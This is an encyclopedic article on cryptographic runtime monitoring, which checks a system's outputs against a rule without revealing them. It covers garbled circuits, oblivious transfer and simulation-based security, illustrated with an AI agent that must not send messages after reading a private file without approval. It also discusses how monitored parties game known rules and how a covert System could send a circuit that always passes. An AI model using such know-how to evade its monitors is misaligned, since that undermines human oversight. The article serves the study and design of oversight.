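# Privacy-preserving runtime monitoring of AI systems

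## Checking a running system without seeing inside it

Privacy-preserving runtime monitoring is a family of cryptographic methods for checking whether a running system follows a rule without showing its outputs to the checker. For example, a bank could show an auditor every day that its transactions comply with a regulation. The auditor would receive only one bit a day, pass or fail. Some versions also hide the rule, so the bank does not learn what the auditor is looking for. The System is the party being monitored, which holds the private data and produces the outputs. The Monitor is the party that checks those outputs against a rule.

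The methods combine runtime verification, the study of how to check programs while they run, with secure computation. In secure computation, a branch of cryptography, several parties compute a function of their private inputs and reveal only the result. Cryptographers have worked on secure computation since the 1980s, but it has been applied to monitoring only since 2019.

### One run instead of every run

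Computer scientists have two classical ways to verify a system's behaviour before it runs. In model checking, a tool explores every state that a formal model of the system can reach. In theorem proving, experts prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. Both guarantees cover every possible run. But both methods need the source code or a model of it, as Karimi (2026) points out in the master's thesis *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*. They are therefore of little use to an outsider who cannot get the code. In addition, the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of components, and proofs take a great deal of skilled labour.

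Runtime verification checks the run in progress instead of making a claim about every possible run. The Monitor reads events as the System produces them and checks at each step whether the sequence so far conforms to the rule. It needs no source code and can handle systems far too large to model. However, it covers only the behavior it observes, so a year without violations doesn't show what the System would do with an input it never received.

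The Monitor can check the System offline, using a stored log, or online, while the System runs. Karimi further divides online monitoring by whether the System waits for each verdict. A synchronous Monitor makes it wait, which catches every violation before the next step but slows the System by the duration of each check. An asynchronous Monitor lets the System continue and may report violations late. This choice matters more in private monitoring than in ordinary monitoring because cryptography makes each check slower, often by a large factor.

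A *round* is one observation step, after which the Monitor gets one verdict. Its length depends on the application. Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025) suggest daily rounds for banks, monthly ones for hospitals and a round every second for autopilots and metro systems. Karimi's thesis builds on this conference paper and shares its title. In round r, the System feeds a string of s bits, the *observable output* σ[r], into the check. The sequence σ[1], σ[2], σ[3] and so on is the *trace*. Because a round involves only these s bits and not the System's whole state space, Henzinger and colleagues consider runtime verification a better candidate for cryptography than model checking.

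### Rules that a finite trace can break

A Monitor only ever has a finite trace, which limits the rules it can check. The relevant distinction is between safety and liveness, terms the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced for programs in 1977. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, such as a train moving with its doors open. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as a door opening after someone presses the button.

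*Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka et al., 2022) gives the standard definition of a safety property. A finite trace is a *bad prefix* for a rule if every infinite continuation of it breaks the rule. A rule is a *safety property* if every infinite trace that breaks it begins with a bad prefix. So every violation shows up after finitely many rounds, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

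The Monitor can never report a violation of a liveness property, such as "the door eventually opens," because no finite trace is a bad prefix. However long the passenger has waited, the door may still open. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property. "The door opens within five seconds of the button press" is already violated once five seconds have passed with the door shut. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of a run is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, so the liveness part is roughly what a safety monitor leaves out. In practice the loss is probably small, because people who need something to happen usually need it by a certain time.

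### The rule as a circuit

Henzinger and colleagues write the rule, or *specification*, as a state machine. The machine has m bits of memory, the *specification state* μ[r], which starts at a fixed value μ[1]. Two functions define everything else:

μ[r+1] = nextstate(σ[r], μ[r])

verdict in round r = flag(σ[r], μ[r])

The first function updates the memory from the latest output. The second returns the *flag*, a bit that is 1 if the trace so far violates the specification and 0 otherwise. Software then compiles both functions into one Boolean circuit, a fixed network of gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The circuit has s + m input wires and m + 1 output wires. The m output wires for the new memory feed back into the input for the next round.

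The cryptographic protocols need the specification as a circuit because they work through a computation gate by gate. A circuit is also more compact than the obvious alternative, an automaton that lists every possible state separately. For a specification with m bits of memory, that automaton can need up to 2^m states. In one of their tests, Henzinger and colleagues use the rule that a parallel program must never lock or unlock the same lock twice in a row. This rule takes 5,700 gates as a circuit, but would need at least 2^300 states as an explicit automaton.

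The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions such as opening files and sending email. After reading a private file, the agent in this example must not send an external message until a person approves. Its observable output has three bits, *read*, *approve* and *send*, each of which is 1 in a round where that event occurs. One bit of state is enough to check the rule. It starts at 0 and is 1 when the agent has read a private file and nobody has approved since.

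nextstate = (μ OR read) AND NOT approve

flag = μ AND send

Suppose the agent reads a private file in the first round, does nothing in the second and sends a message in the third.

| Round | read | approve | send | μ at the start | flag | μ for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The flag is raised in round 3. If a person had approved in round 2, μ would have dropped to 0 and the same message would have passed. The round 3 output is identical to that of an agent sending a harmless message without having read anything, and only the state bit distinguishes the two cases. This also makes the state sensitive. Seeing μ after round 1 would reveal to the Monitor that the agent had just opened a private file, even though no violation had occurred.

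Even for a rule this small, the English wording leaves some decisions open. The flag depends on the old value of μ, so it misses an agent that reads and sends within a single round. Replacing the flag with (μ OR read) AND send would catch that case, but it would also flag an agent that sent first and read afterwards in the same round. An approval that arrives in the same round as the message comes too late to prevent the flag, and one approval clears all earlier reads, however many files they involved. A strict safety flag should stay at 1 once a violation has occurred, whereas this one falls back to 0 in round 4 if the agent sends nothing. A second state bit that turns to 1 at the first violation and stays there would fix this. Alternatively, the Monitor can stop at the first 1, since the protocol of Henzinger and colleagues lets it answer "proceed" or "terminate" after each round.

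### Why the System hides its outputs

Runtime verification can work without the source code but still needs the trace, which the system's owner may be unwilling to hand over. Often the trace contains other people's data. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Waga, Matsuoka et al., 2024) considers a server that warns drivers about slow traffic ahead, and notes that the vehicle positions the server collects could reveal where the drivers live. In other cases, the owner wants to protect trade secrets. *Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini et al., 2026) mentions a bank that wants to prove compliance without exposing its trading algorithms, and a medical device manufacturer that seeks certification without exposing its control logic.

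A system's outputs can reveal its design even when the design itself is kept hidden. An outside testing company that chooses the inputs to a new chip or engine and sees the outputs may learn how one maps to the other, as Koll, Abbas and Rosulek (2026) observe in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing*. The usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement, which sets a penalty for passing the secret on but doesn't stop the tester from learning it. Even if the Monitor is honest, an attacker could break into it and take the traces.

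The simplest alternative is for the System to run the check itself and publish the verdict. Henzinger and colleagues reject this for settings that call for a third party, arguing that the public would have little confidence in hospitals that were certified only by themselves. English ambulance services supply some evidence for that view. They had a target of reaching 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and recorded their own times. *Hitting and Missing Targets by Ambulance Services for Emergency Calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that an audit that followed complaints from whistle-blowers found in 2006 that six of 31 ambulance trusts had failed to record their response times accurately. Some did not start the clock when the call came in, and some changed a call's urgency after the job was over. This is good evidence against relying on self-reported results, but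 weaker evidence that private monitoring would solve the problem, because the errors were in the recorded times and a cryptographic check on the same times would have produced the same reassuring verdict.

### Why the Monitor may hide its rule

In many settings the rule is public, and nobody gains from hiding it. Sometimes it is kept secret for commercial reasons. Testing companies refine their specifications over years of working on different designs, and showing those specifications to each client would give that knowledge away. Banno and colleagues add that a rule may contain parameters its owner derived from private data.

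The more interesting reason to keep a monitor's specification secret is to prevent gaming. In *Monitoring in the Dark*, Koll, Hang and colleagues (2025) imagine a traffic authority that monitors drones, and suggest that operators who knew the exact specification might fly to satisfy the monitor. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe real cases from the English National Health Service in the early 2000s, when the government published about 50 kinds of targets for each health care organisation and managers risked dismissal for missing them. One target required general practitioners to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister that many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Bevan and Hood connect such behaviour to the economist Charles Goodhart's law, originally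 about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control, because people change their conduct when they know how the data will be used.

Henzinger and colleagues base their argument for secret rules mainly on the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England, where they say financial targets led to the neglect of patients. However, Robert Francis, who chaired the public inquiry, named a different primary cause in a February 2013 letter summarising its findings, which Civitas (2013), a London think tank, quotes. He blamed "a serious failure on the part of a provider Trust Board", which did not listen to patients and staff and tolerated poor standards. The pursuit of national access targets, balanced books and foundation trust status was a cause "in part". The case supports the claim that known targets can distract an organisation from its purpose,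 but it does not show that secret targets would have saved the patients.

The hospital analogy has a further problem, because the government published its targets so that managers would work towards them, and a rule that nobody knows cannot guide anyone. Secrecy seems better suited to rules meant only for detection, such as a check for signs of neglect that runs alongside the public standards. Even then, if the System does not know a rule, it cannot correct its course before violating it or argue that the rule is a bad one.

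### From a proposal in 2019 to the protocols of 2026

The literature is small and recent. *Private Runtime Verification* (Abbas, 2019), a short report on work in progress, proposed a monitoring process that judges traces correctly without learning anything about them, though the online version had to show the rule to the System. In 2022, Banno and colleagues hid both the traces and the rule using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it. Waga and colleagues extended this protocol to numerical signals such as blood glucose levels and distances between cars. In both designs, only the System reads the verdict. In 2025, Henzinger and colleagues gave the verdict to the Monitor instead, using garbled circuits, which are encrypted circuits that a receiver can evaluate on one input without seeing the values inside. Koll, Hang and colleagues used garbled circuits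 the same year to compute *robustness*, a real number for how far a trace is from violating or satisfying a specification. In March 2026, Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues divided the Monitor among several computers, which made each round much faster. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, October 2026) introduced a more efficient way to compute robustness, and a companion paper by the same three built it into an automated search for bugs. Most of these protocols assume *semi-honest* parties, who follow the protocol exactly but try to infer more from what they receive.

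Almost all of this work is about banks, hospitals, medical devices and vehicles. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas briefly mention the red-teaming of machine learning models, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, as a growing market for outside testing, but they have physical systems in mind. The case of the agent with the private file extends this work to a problem its authors did not set out to solve.

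## What it means for the monitor to learn nothing else

A private monitoring protocol should give the Monitor one bit per round and nothing else, but "nothing else" is hard to define precisely. The messages the Monitor receives depend on the System's outputs, so in some sense they contain the secret. The Monitor also has prior knowledge that no protocol can remove. For example, an auditor already knows that banks make more payments on weekdays than on Sundays. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on security proofs, describes the same problem for encryption. An eavesdropper may already know that a message is in English, and this has nothing to do with how good the encryption is.

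Cryptographers define privacy by comparison. They imagine a world in which the parties clearly cannot learn too much, and they call a real protocol private if no party learns more from it than it would in the imagined world.

### The trusted third party

In the imagined world, called the *ideal setting*, a third party that nobody can corrupt does the monitoring. Henzinger and colleagues describe two versions. When both parties know the specification, the Monitor starts by giving the third party only the starting state, μ[1]. When only the Monitor knows it, the Monitor also hands over the circuit that computes nextstate and flag. The rounds then run the same way in both versions:

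1. The System sends σ[r] to the third party.
2. The third party computes flag(σ[r], μ[r]) and sends the Monitor this one bit.
3. The third party computes μ[r+1] and keeps it for the next round, without showing it to anyone.

In the example of the agent and the private file, the agent's owner would send 100, 000 and 001 over the three rounds, with the bits in the order *read*, *approve*, *send*. The Monitor would receive 0, 0 and 1.

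Even the ideal setting leaks some information. Both parties can count the rounds, and the flags carry some information about the outputs. The third party also cannot tell whether the System sent its true outputs. A secure protocol only has to match this setting, so choosing the setting partly means deciding who should learn what. In Koll and colleagues' setting, for instance, the third party announces the robustness of a trace to both the system's designer and its tester.

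### Views and simulators

In a real protocol, the System and the Monitor exchange messages directly, with no third party. A party's *view* consists of its own input, the random bits it drew and all the messages it received. The random bits are included because they can help the party read those messages. For example, if the Monitor drew a secret key at random, it can use the key to decrypt messages that would otherwise look like noise. The view can leave out the messages the party sent, since the party can recompute them from the rest.

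A *simulator* is an efficient algorithm that generates a party's complete view using only what the party would have in the ideal setting, which is its own input and output. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the *security parameter* n, which sets the length of the keys.

Suppose that a simulator for the Monitor exists, and that no efficient test can tell its made-up views from real ones. Suppose also that the Monitor has written a clever program, A, which examines a view and guesses whether the agent opened a private file in round 1. The existence of the simulator shows that A is useless, or at least that the real messages do nothing to help it:

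1. The Monitor can run the simulator on its own input and the flags, and then run A on the made-up view.
2. If A guessed right noticeably more often on real views than on made-up ones, anyone who knew the true answer could use A to tell the two kinds of view apart. The definition lets the test know the true trace, so this would count as a successful test.
3. By assumption no such test exists, so A does about equally well on both.
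4. The made-up view came from the Monitor's input and the flags alone. Whatever A can find out, the Monitor could therefore have found out in the ideal setting.

The argument works for any program A, so nobody has to list in advance which facts the protocol should protect. It also covers the auditor who knows about weekdays, because he has that knowledge in both worlds.

The protocol would not be private under this definition if the System also sent the Monitor the state μ[2] after round 1. That bit is 1 if the agent opens a private file in that round and 0 if it does nothing. The flag is 0 in both cases, so the simulator gets the same information and must output 1 in place of μ[2] with the same probability p. For a test that reads this bit, the gap between the real and simulated views is 1 − p in the first case and p in the second. At least one of these gaps is one half or more, whichever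 simulator is used.

### The definitions of correctness and security

The precise form of "no efficient test can tell" is *computational indistinguishability*. A test D reads a view and answers 0 or 1. Real views X and simulated views Y are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient D satisfies

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

for some *negligible* function ε, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. The function 2^(−n) is an example. The same ε has to work for all inputs. A protocol therefore can't protect ordinary traces and leave a few strange ones exposed.

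Henzinger and colleagues use this to define what a monitoring protocol π has to achieve. It is *correct* if removing the third party does not change the verdicts. For every circuit C, starting state μ[1] and trace σ, and for every fixed d,

Pr[the Monitor's verdicts under π equal those in the ideal setting] > 1 − 1/n^d

once n is large enough. The definition tolerates rare failures because decryption with random keys can go wrong by chance. In the protocol of Henzinger and colleagues this happens with a probability of about 2^(−100) per gate. A circuit with 100,000 gates could run for a million rounds, and the chance of even one wrong verdict would stay below one in 10^19.

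When both parties know the circuit C, π is *secure* if there are simulators S_Mon and S_Sys such that, for every μ[1] and σ,

S_Mon(μ[1], σ, n) ≈ view_Mon(μ[1], σ, n)

S_Sys(μ[1], σ, n) ≈ view_Sys(μ[1], σ, n)

where ≈ stands for computational indistinguishability. The notation is slightly misleading, because μ[1] and σ appear as arguments of both simulators. They only identify the run that the two views belong to. The Monitor's simulator gets μ[1] and the flags, but not σ. The System's simulator gets σ, but not μ[1].

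When the rule is secret, (C, μ[1]) replaces μ[1] throughout. The same two simulators must now work for every circuit, and the System's simulator must work without C. In their proof, Henzinger and colleagues give that simulator the number of gates and the flags, neither of which the System gets in the ideal setting. The System needs the gate count to prepare its messages, and it can read each flag from the Monitor's reply of "proceed" or "terminate". So even under a secret rule, the System learns whether it has passed so far and how large the circuit is.

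Correctness and security can be separate conditions here because the inputs fully determine the flag. Lindell gives an example where separating them would fail. Two parties pool their data, and each should receive its own independent random sample, but a faulty protocol gives both the same sample. A simulator can imitate each party's view, yet each party knows what the other received. For random outputs, the definition has to compare a party's view and both parties' outputs together.

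The table applies the definition to the agent after three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Does the Monitor's simulator get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output σ[r] | 100 | 000 | 001 | No |
| State μ[r] | 0 | 1 | 1 | Only μ[1] = 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes, all three |

The simulator also gets the circuit for the rule and the security parameter. From these inputs, it must generate three rounds of messages. The simulator that Henzinger and colleagues construct can set both μ[2] and μ[3] to 0, although their true values were 1, because it doesn't try to work out the missing states. It only ensures that the flags come out as 0, 0 and 1. No efficient test can distinguish the generated messages from the real ones, because the real messages encrypt the state.

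### Semi-honest, covert and malicious parties

All of this assumes that the parties follow the protocol. Lindell's (2021) review of the field, *Secure Multiparty Computation*, distinguishes three levels of bad behaviour.

A *semi-honest* Monitor runs the agreed software unchanged but saves every message and later searches the messages for hints about which files the agent opened.

A *covert* party is willing to cheat, but the protocol catches each attempt with a fixed probability. A covert System might send an encrypted circuit that always produces the flag 0, hoping that the Monitor will not pick it for a spot check. Because such cheating may succeed, the model suits parties that the risk of being caught would deter, such as a bank that could lose its licence.

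A *malicious* party may do anything. Lindell's tutorial gives an example from oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. The tutorial analyses a protocol that is provably secure against semi-honest parties. In this protocol, the receiver sends two numbers and is supposed to know the secret behind only one of them. A malicious receiver can prepare both numbers so that it knows both secrets. It can then read both messages, and the sender cannot detect this.

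Cryptographers study the semi-honest case first because it is much easier. They know exactly what the adversary will do, so the simulator only has to produce a view and doesn't have to respond to unexpected moves. Protocols for semi-honest parties are also often a first step towards stronger ones.

The assumption is sometimes realistic as well. Henzinger and colleagues have in mind a regulator and a service provider, who have institutional reasons to follow the protocol but may be curious about each other's data. Contractual penalties and audits make the assumption more plausible, especially if an outsider has inspected the code that each side runs. Semi-honest security also covers a thief who breaks into the Monitor's computers after the protocol has run and copies everything on them. If the Monitor has followed the protocol, the thief gets only the Monitor's view.

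Still, semi-honest security is a weak standard. It does not cover a party that chooses its random bits non-randomly, and that deviation alone can completely break some protocols. According to Lindell's review, semi-honest security is often insufficient today.

Lindell points out that some tasks become trivial when everyone is semi-honest. For example, a party that wants to prove a statement can just say that it is true. Monitoring is one of these tasks when the rule and the starting state are both public. The System could compute each flag itself and send it to the Monitor. The flags would be right, because a semi-honest System computes them faithfully, and the Monitor would see nothing else. Self-certification, which Henzinger and colleagues reject for hospitals, would therefore satisfy their own definition. If the rule or the starting state is secret, the System cannot compute the flags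 by itself. But if both are public, the case for using cryptography depends on how well it protects against a System that might deviate from the protocol, which the semi-honest definition does not cover.

### Privacy against unlimited computing power

The definitions so far rule out only efficient tests. This is *computational* privacy, and it rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key and decrypt the messages. The security theorems of Henzinger and colleagues also limit the number of rounds to a fixed polynomial in n, because each round slightly increases the advantage a test might have.

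*Information-theoretic* privacy needs no such assumption. A party's view has the same distribution whatever the secret is, so more computing power doesn't help the party learn it. For example, to hide a bit b, the System can draw a random bit k and send b XOR k, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The message is 1 with probability one half whether b is 0 or 1, so on its own it reveals nothing about b. Whole protocols can also have this property. *How to Simulate It in Isabelle* (2018) translates the semi-honest definition into Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and includes a protocol from which even an adversary with unlimited computing power learns nothing extra.

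The difference matters most for data that has to stay secret for a long time, because a Monitor can store the messages it receives for decades. The secret-rule protocol of Henzinger and colleagues relies on the hardness of a problem that a large quantum computer could solve easily by computing discrete logarithms. The computer's owner could then recover outputs from the stored messages, even though those outputs were safe when the System sent them.

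With only two parties, there is no general way to avoid hardness assumptions. The general information-theoretic methods that Lindell's review lists all need a majority of honest parties, and there is no such majority if either the System or the Monitor is corrupt. Karimi and colleagues get stronger privacy by dividing the Monitor among several computers and giving each a random-looking share of every output. Their guarantee holds against unlimited computing power only if every step avoids hardness assumptions, including the steps that convert shares from one format to another. If even one conversion uses garbled circuits, the privacy of the whole protocol is only computational.

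## When both sides know the rule: garbled circuits that carry state from round to round

Suppose the System and the Monitor both know the rule, as they would with a published regulation. The Monitor should still learn only the flag in each round. Henzinger and colleagues achieve this with their *Open Specification Protocol*, which adapts the garbled circuit, a method from the 1980s. Andrew Yao first presented the method in talks. According to *Garbling Schemes*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson were the first to write it down, and Beaver, Micali and Rogaway later named it. A full security proof took about two decades to appear. Lindell and Pinkas (2006) believed that theirs, in *A Proof of Security of Yao’s Protocol for Two-Party Computation*, was the first.

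### Garbling one gate

In a garbled circuit, random strings called *labels* stand in for bits. In the example of the agent and the private file, a gate computes flag = μ AND send. The System draws six random labels for this gate: M0 and M1 for the two values of μ, S0 and S1 for *send*, and F0 and F1 for the flag. For each combination of inputs, it encrypts the correct flag label, using the two input labels as keys.

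| μ | send | flag | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | F0, locked with M0 and S0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | F0, locked with M0 and S1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | F0, locked with M1 and S0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | F1, locked with M1 and S1 |

The System shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them to the Monitor. If μ is 1, *send* is 0, and the Monitor has the matching labels, M1 and S0, it can use them to open one row, which contains F0. Lindell and Pinkas compare the rows to four boxes with two padlocks each, where any pair of keys opens exactly one box.

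The Monitor now has three labels, but it doesn't know which bits they stand for. M0 and M1 are both random strings of the same length, so a Monitor that sees only one cannot tell which it is. The shuffling is necessary because the position of the opened row would otherwise reveal both inputs. If the System also discloses which string is F0 and which is F1, the Monitor can read the flag, but it still cannot tell which of the three input combinations with flag 0 occurred.

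The Monitor must also recognise the right row, since decrypting with the wrong keys still produces a string of bits. Henzinger and colleagues attach 100 ones to the end of each label before encrypting it. A wrongly decrypted row ends in 100 ones with probability 2^(−100), which causes the tiny error rate of their protocol. Lindell and Pinkas mention an alternative in which each decrypted value also indicates which row to open in the next table. This removes the error, and the Monitor no longer has to try all four rows.

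### Oblivious transfer

The System knows the bit *send*, so it sends the Monitor the matching label. The label for μ is harder to deliver in the first round, because the starting state μ[1] is the Monitor's own input and may be secret. If the Monitor asked for M1, the System would learn that the state is 1. If the System sent both M0 and M1, the Monitor could evaluate the gate for both states. With μ set to 1, the flag equals *send*, so the Monitor would learn whether the agent had sent a message even if the agent had never opened a private file.

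Oblivious transfer solves this problem. The System supplies both labels, and the Monitor supplies its bit b. The Monitor receives the label for b but learns nothing about the other label, and the System learns nothing about b. Henzinger and colleagues use a protocol that Mihir Bellare and Silvio Micali published in 1989. It works in a mathematical group with a public element g, where raising g to a power is easy but recovering the exponent from the result is infeasible.

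1. The System picks a random group element C and sends it to the Monitor.
2. The Monitor picks a random exponent k. It computes two public keys, pk_b = g^k and pk_(1−b) = C/g^k, and sends both in the fixed order pk_0, pk_1.
3. The System checks that pk_0 · pk_1 = C. For each i, it picks a random exponent r_i and sends g^(r_i) together with H(pk_i^(r_i)) XOR x_i, where x_i is the label for bit i and H is a hash function.
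4. The Monitor raises g^(r_b) to the power k. The result equals pk_b^(r_b), so the Monitor can compute the hash and recover x_b.

The System sees two random group elements whose product is C, and they have the same distribution whether b is 0 or 1. To open the other ciphertext in the same way, the Monitor would need the exponent that turns g into C/g^k, which it cannot find because the System chose C at random. The check in step 3 also prevents a dishonest Monitor from choosing two public keys whose exponents it knows. If it knew both, it could add them to get the exponent of C.

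In the agent example, everyone knows that the state starts at 0, so the System could just send M0. Oblivious transfer is useful when the Monitor wants to keep the starting state secret. This lets a public rule have a secret parameter. For example, if a rule limits an agent to T messages a day, the Monitor can put T into μ[1], and the public circuit can copy it unchanged from one round to the next. The System then knows that there is a limit but not what it is, at least until the agent exceeds it.

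### From one gate to a circuit

To garble a whole circuit, the System draws two labels for every wire and makes a table for every gate. The Monitor starts from the input labels and opens one row in each gate's table, where it finds a label that serves as a key for the next table, until it reaches the outputs. The System reveals what the labels mean only for the outputs that the Monitor may read. The number of oblivious transfers depends on how many input bits the Monitor has, not on the size of the circuit.

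The agent's rule needs three gates. The first computes μ OR *read*, the second combines the result with NOT *approve* to give the next state, and the third computes the flag. NOT needs no gate of its own, because a gate's table can represent any function of two bits. Henzinger and colleagues describe their circuits using only NAND gates, which output 0 exactly when both inputs are 1, but note that this protocol also works with other gate types.

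### Why an ordinary garbled circuit works only once

Yao's method computes a function once, but the Monitor has to evaluate the same circuit in every round, so the System has to garble the circuit again each time. In the example, *read* is 1 in round 1 and 0 in round 2. If the System reused the old tables, the Monitor would end up with both labels for *read*. It would see that the bit had changed, and it could evaluate the circuit on combinations of inputs that never occurred together.

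The specification state is also a problem, because someone has to carry μ[2] from the first circuit to the second. The Monitor must not read it, and if the System could read it, the System might learn something about a secret starting state. The two parties could split the state into random-looking shares, one each, but the Monitor would then have to feed its share into the next circuit by oblivious transfer, which Henzinger and colleagues say requires three or more messages in every round.

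### The Open Specification Protocol

Henzinger and colleagues keep the state as labels. After evaluating a round, the Monitor holds one label for each bit of the new state but cannot read the state. The System reuses each bit's pair of labels for the state input of the next circuit, so the Monitor already has the keys it needs for that input.

Write in_i^b[r] for the label that represents value b of the i-th state bit at the start of round r, and out_i^b[r] for the corresponding label at the end of the round. In round 1, the System draws the labels in_i^0[1] and in_i^1[1] for each of the m state bits, and the Monitor obtains one of each pair by oblivious transfer. Each round then runs as follows:

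1. The System draws two fresh random labels for every wire except those that carry the state into the circuit.
2. From round 2 on, the System sets in_i^b[r] = out_i^b[r−1] for both values of b and every state bit i.
3. The System garbles every gate with these labels and shuffles the rows of each table.
4. The System sends the Monitor all the tables, one label for each bit of σ[r], and both flag labels, marked 0 and 1.
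5. The Monitor evaluates the circuit, compares the resulting flag label with the two it received, and answers "proceed" or "terminate". It keeps the state-output labels for the next round.

Disclosing both flag labels is harmless. They are new in every round and are not keys to anything, because the protocol does not let an output wire feed another gate in the same circuit. The state labels, however, are keys to the next round's tables, so the System must never disclose both labels of a pair.

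The choice of which party garbles also affects how many oblivious transfers are needed. The garbler can send the labels for its own input directly, while the other party needs an oblivious transfer for each of its input bits. All the new data comes from the System, so if the Monitor garbled, the System would need s oblivious transfers in every round. If the System garbles, the Monitor needs only m oblivious transfers in total, however long the monitoring lasts. After that, one message per round is enough, because the Monitor only contributes labels it already holds. The parties also don't have to fix the number of rounds in advance.

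Henzinger and colleagues note that this helps where the hardware for two-way communication is missing, although the oblivious transfers at the start still need it. Karimi's thesis moves the oblivious transfers into a setup phase before round 1. Karimi is more reserved about the benefit and describes the one-message limit as a convenient way of counting, since a message can be very large and computation takes more time than sending messages back and forth. The message is modest for a small rule. For the agent's rule, it contains twelve encrypted rows, three labels for the outputs and two labels for the flag. With 128-bit labels and 100 bits of padding per row, the message is 422 bytes, which is still a lot for checking three bits.

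### Two rounds of the agent example

In the table below, the agent opens a private file in round 1 and does nothing in round 2. The labels are invented and have only two characters, whereas a real 128-bit label would have 32. In each pair, the label for 0 comes first.

| Wire | Labels in round 1 | Monitor holds | Labels in round 2 | Monitor holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the start | 4e, b1 | 4e | 93, 2c | 2c |
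| read | 08, d7 | d7 | 61, fa | 61 |
| approve | 3b, a5 | 3b | e0, 17 | e0 |
| send | c9, 52 | c9 | 7d, 86 | 7d |
| μ OR read | f4, 1a | 1a | 35, bb | bb |
| State for the next round | 93, 2c | 2c | 0f, d8 | d8 |
| flag | 6a, e3 | 6a | 49, 90 | 49 |

The Monitor sees only the labels it holds and the other flag label in each round (e3 and 90). It can read the flag, which is 0 in both rounds, and it knows that 4e stands for 0 because the starting state was its own input. It cannot read the other bits.

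At the end of round 1, the Monitor holds 2c, which means the agent has read a private file without approval. If the agent had done nothing, the Monitor would hold 93. Both strings look random, and the Monitor never sees both. In round 2, it uses 2c as a key and gets d8. The state bit has stayed at 1, but the Monitor can't tell, because the System drew d8 independently of 2c.

In round 3, when the agent sends its message, d8 and the label for *send* = 1 decrypt the row containing the flag label for 1. The Monitor then knows that μ and *send* were both 1, since an AND gate outputs 1 only in that case. It would have drawn the same conclusion if a trusted third party had told it the flag.

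Henzinger and colleagues write that neither party learns the state μ[r] after round 1, but the System, the agent's owner, can work it out from the public rule and its own outputs. The protocol only guarantees that the Monitor's messages reveal no more about the state than the flags do.

### Why the labels can be reused

In *Reactive Garbling*, Nielsen and Ranellucci had already developed a general theory of linking garbled circuits through their labels, in which one garbled function passes its encoded output to another and saves its state without further communication between the parties. Karimi's thesis also describes the cryptographic components as standard, but their use in a monitor that needs only one message per round is new.

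Reusing labels to link circuits needs its own security argument, because linking can also go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Nielsen and Ranellucci give the example of garbled RAM, a method for garbling programs that use memory. Its inventors later helped prove the original construction insecure.

Reusing the state labels is safe here mainly because the Monitor only ever holds one label of each state pair. In round 1 it gets this label by oblivious transfer. In later rounds it finds the label in the one row it can open, and any copy of the other label is in a row for which it lacks at least one key. When the pair becomes the input to the next circuit, the Monitor is therefore in the same position as after a new oblivious transfer. Every other wire in the new circuit has fresh labels, so the old tables do not help the Monitor open the new ones. Labels also encrypt only labels further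 along in the computation, so no label ever encrypts itself, either directly or through a chain of other labels.

### The security theorem

The theorem of Henzinger and colleagues says that the Open Specification Protocol is a correct and secure monitoring protocol, without hiding the specification, under four assumptions:

- The encryption in the tables is secure against *chosen-plaintext attacks*. An attacker who can have any messages encrypted still cannot tell which of two messages a new ciphertext contains.
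- The oblivious transfer protocol is secure against semi-honest parties.
- The System and the Monitor are both semi-honest.
- The number of rounds is a fixed polynomial in the security parameter n.

Ordinary one-time encryption would be too weak for the tables, because each input label is a key to two rows in every gate that its wire enters. The label for μ = 1, for example, is a key to two rows of the OR gate and two rows of the flag gate.

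The proof for the System's view is short because the System receives only the oblivious transfer messages and replies of "proceed" or "terminate". By the definition of oblivious transfer security, a simulator can produce the transfer messages without knowing μ[1]. It can copy the replies from the flags.

The Monitor's view is harder to simulate because it contains all the tables. The simulator doesn't know the System's outputs, so it cannot garble the circuit and choose the right input labels. Instead it builds fake tables in which all four rows contain the same label, so the Monitor gets that label whichever row it opens. For the flag, the simulator marks the label the Monitor will find with the correct verdict and an unused random string with the opposite one, so each circuit produces the right flag without computing anything.

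To show that no efficient test can distinguish the fake tables from real ones, the proof replaces the real tables one gate at a time, from the circuit's inputs to its outputs. At each gate, the Monitor can open one row, and the replacement leaves that row's contents unchanged. Each of the other three rows is locked with at least one label the Monitor lacks, so a test that detected a change in their contents could be used to break the encryption. Lindell and Pinkas prove that security against chosen-plaintext attacks is enough for this argument, even though two labels lock each row.

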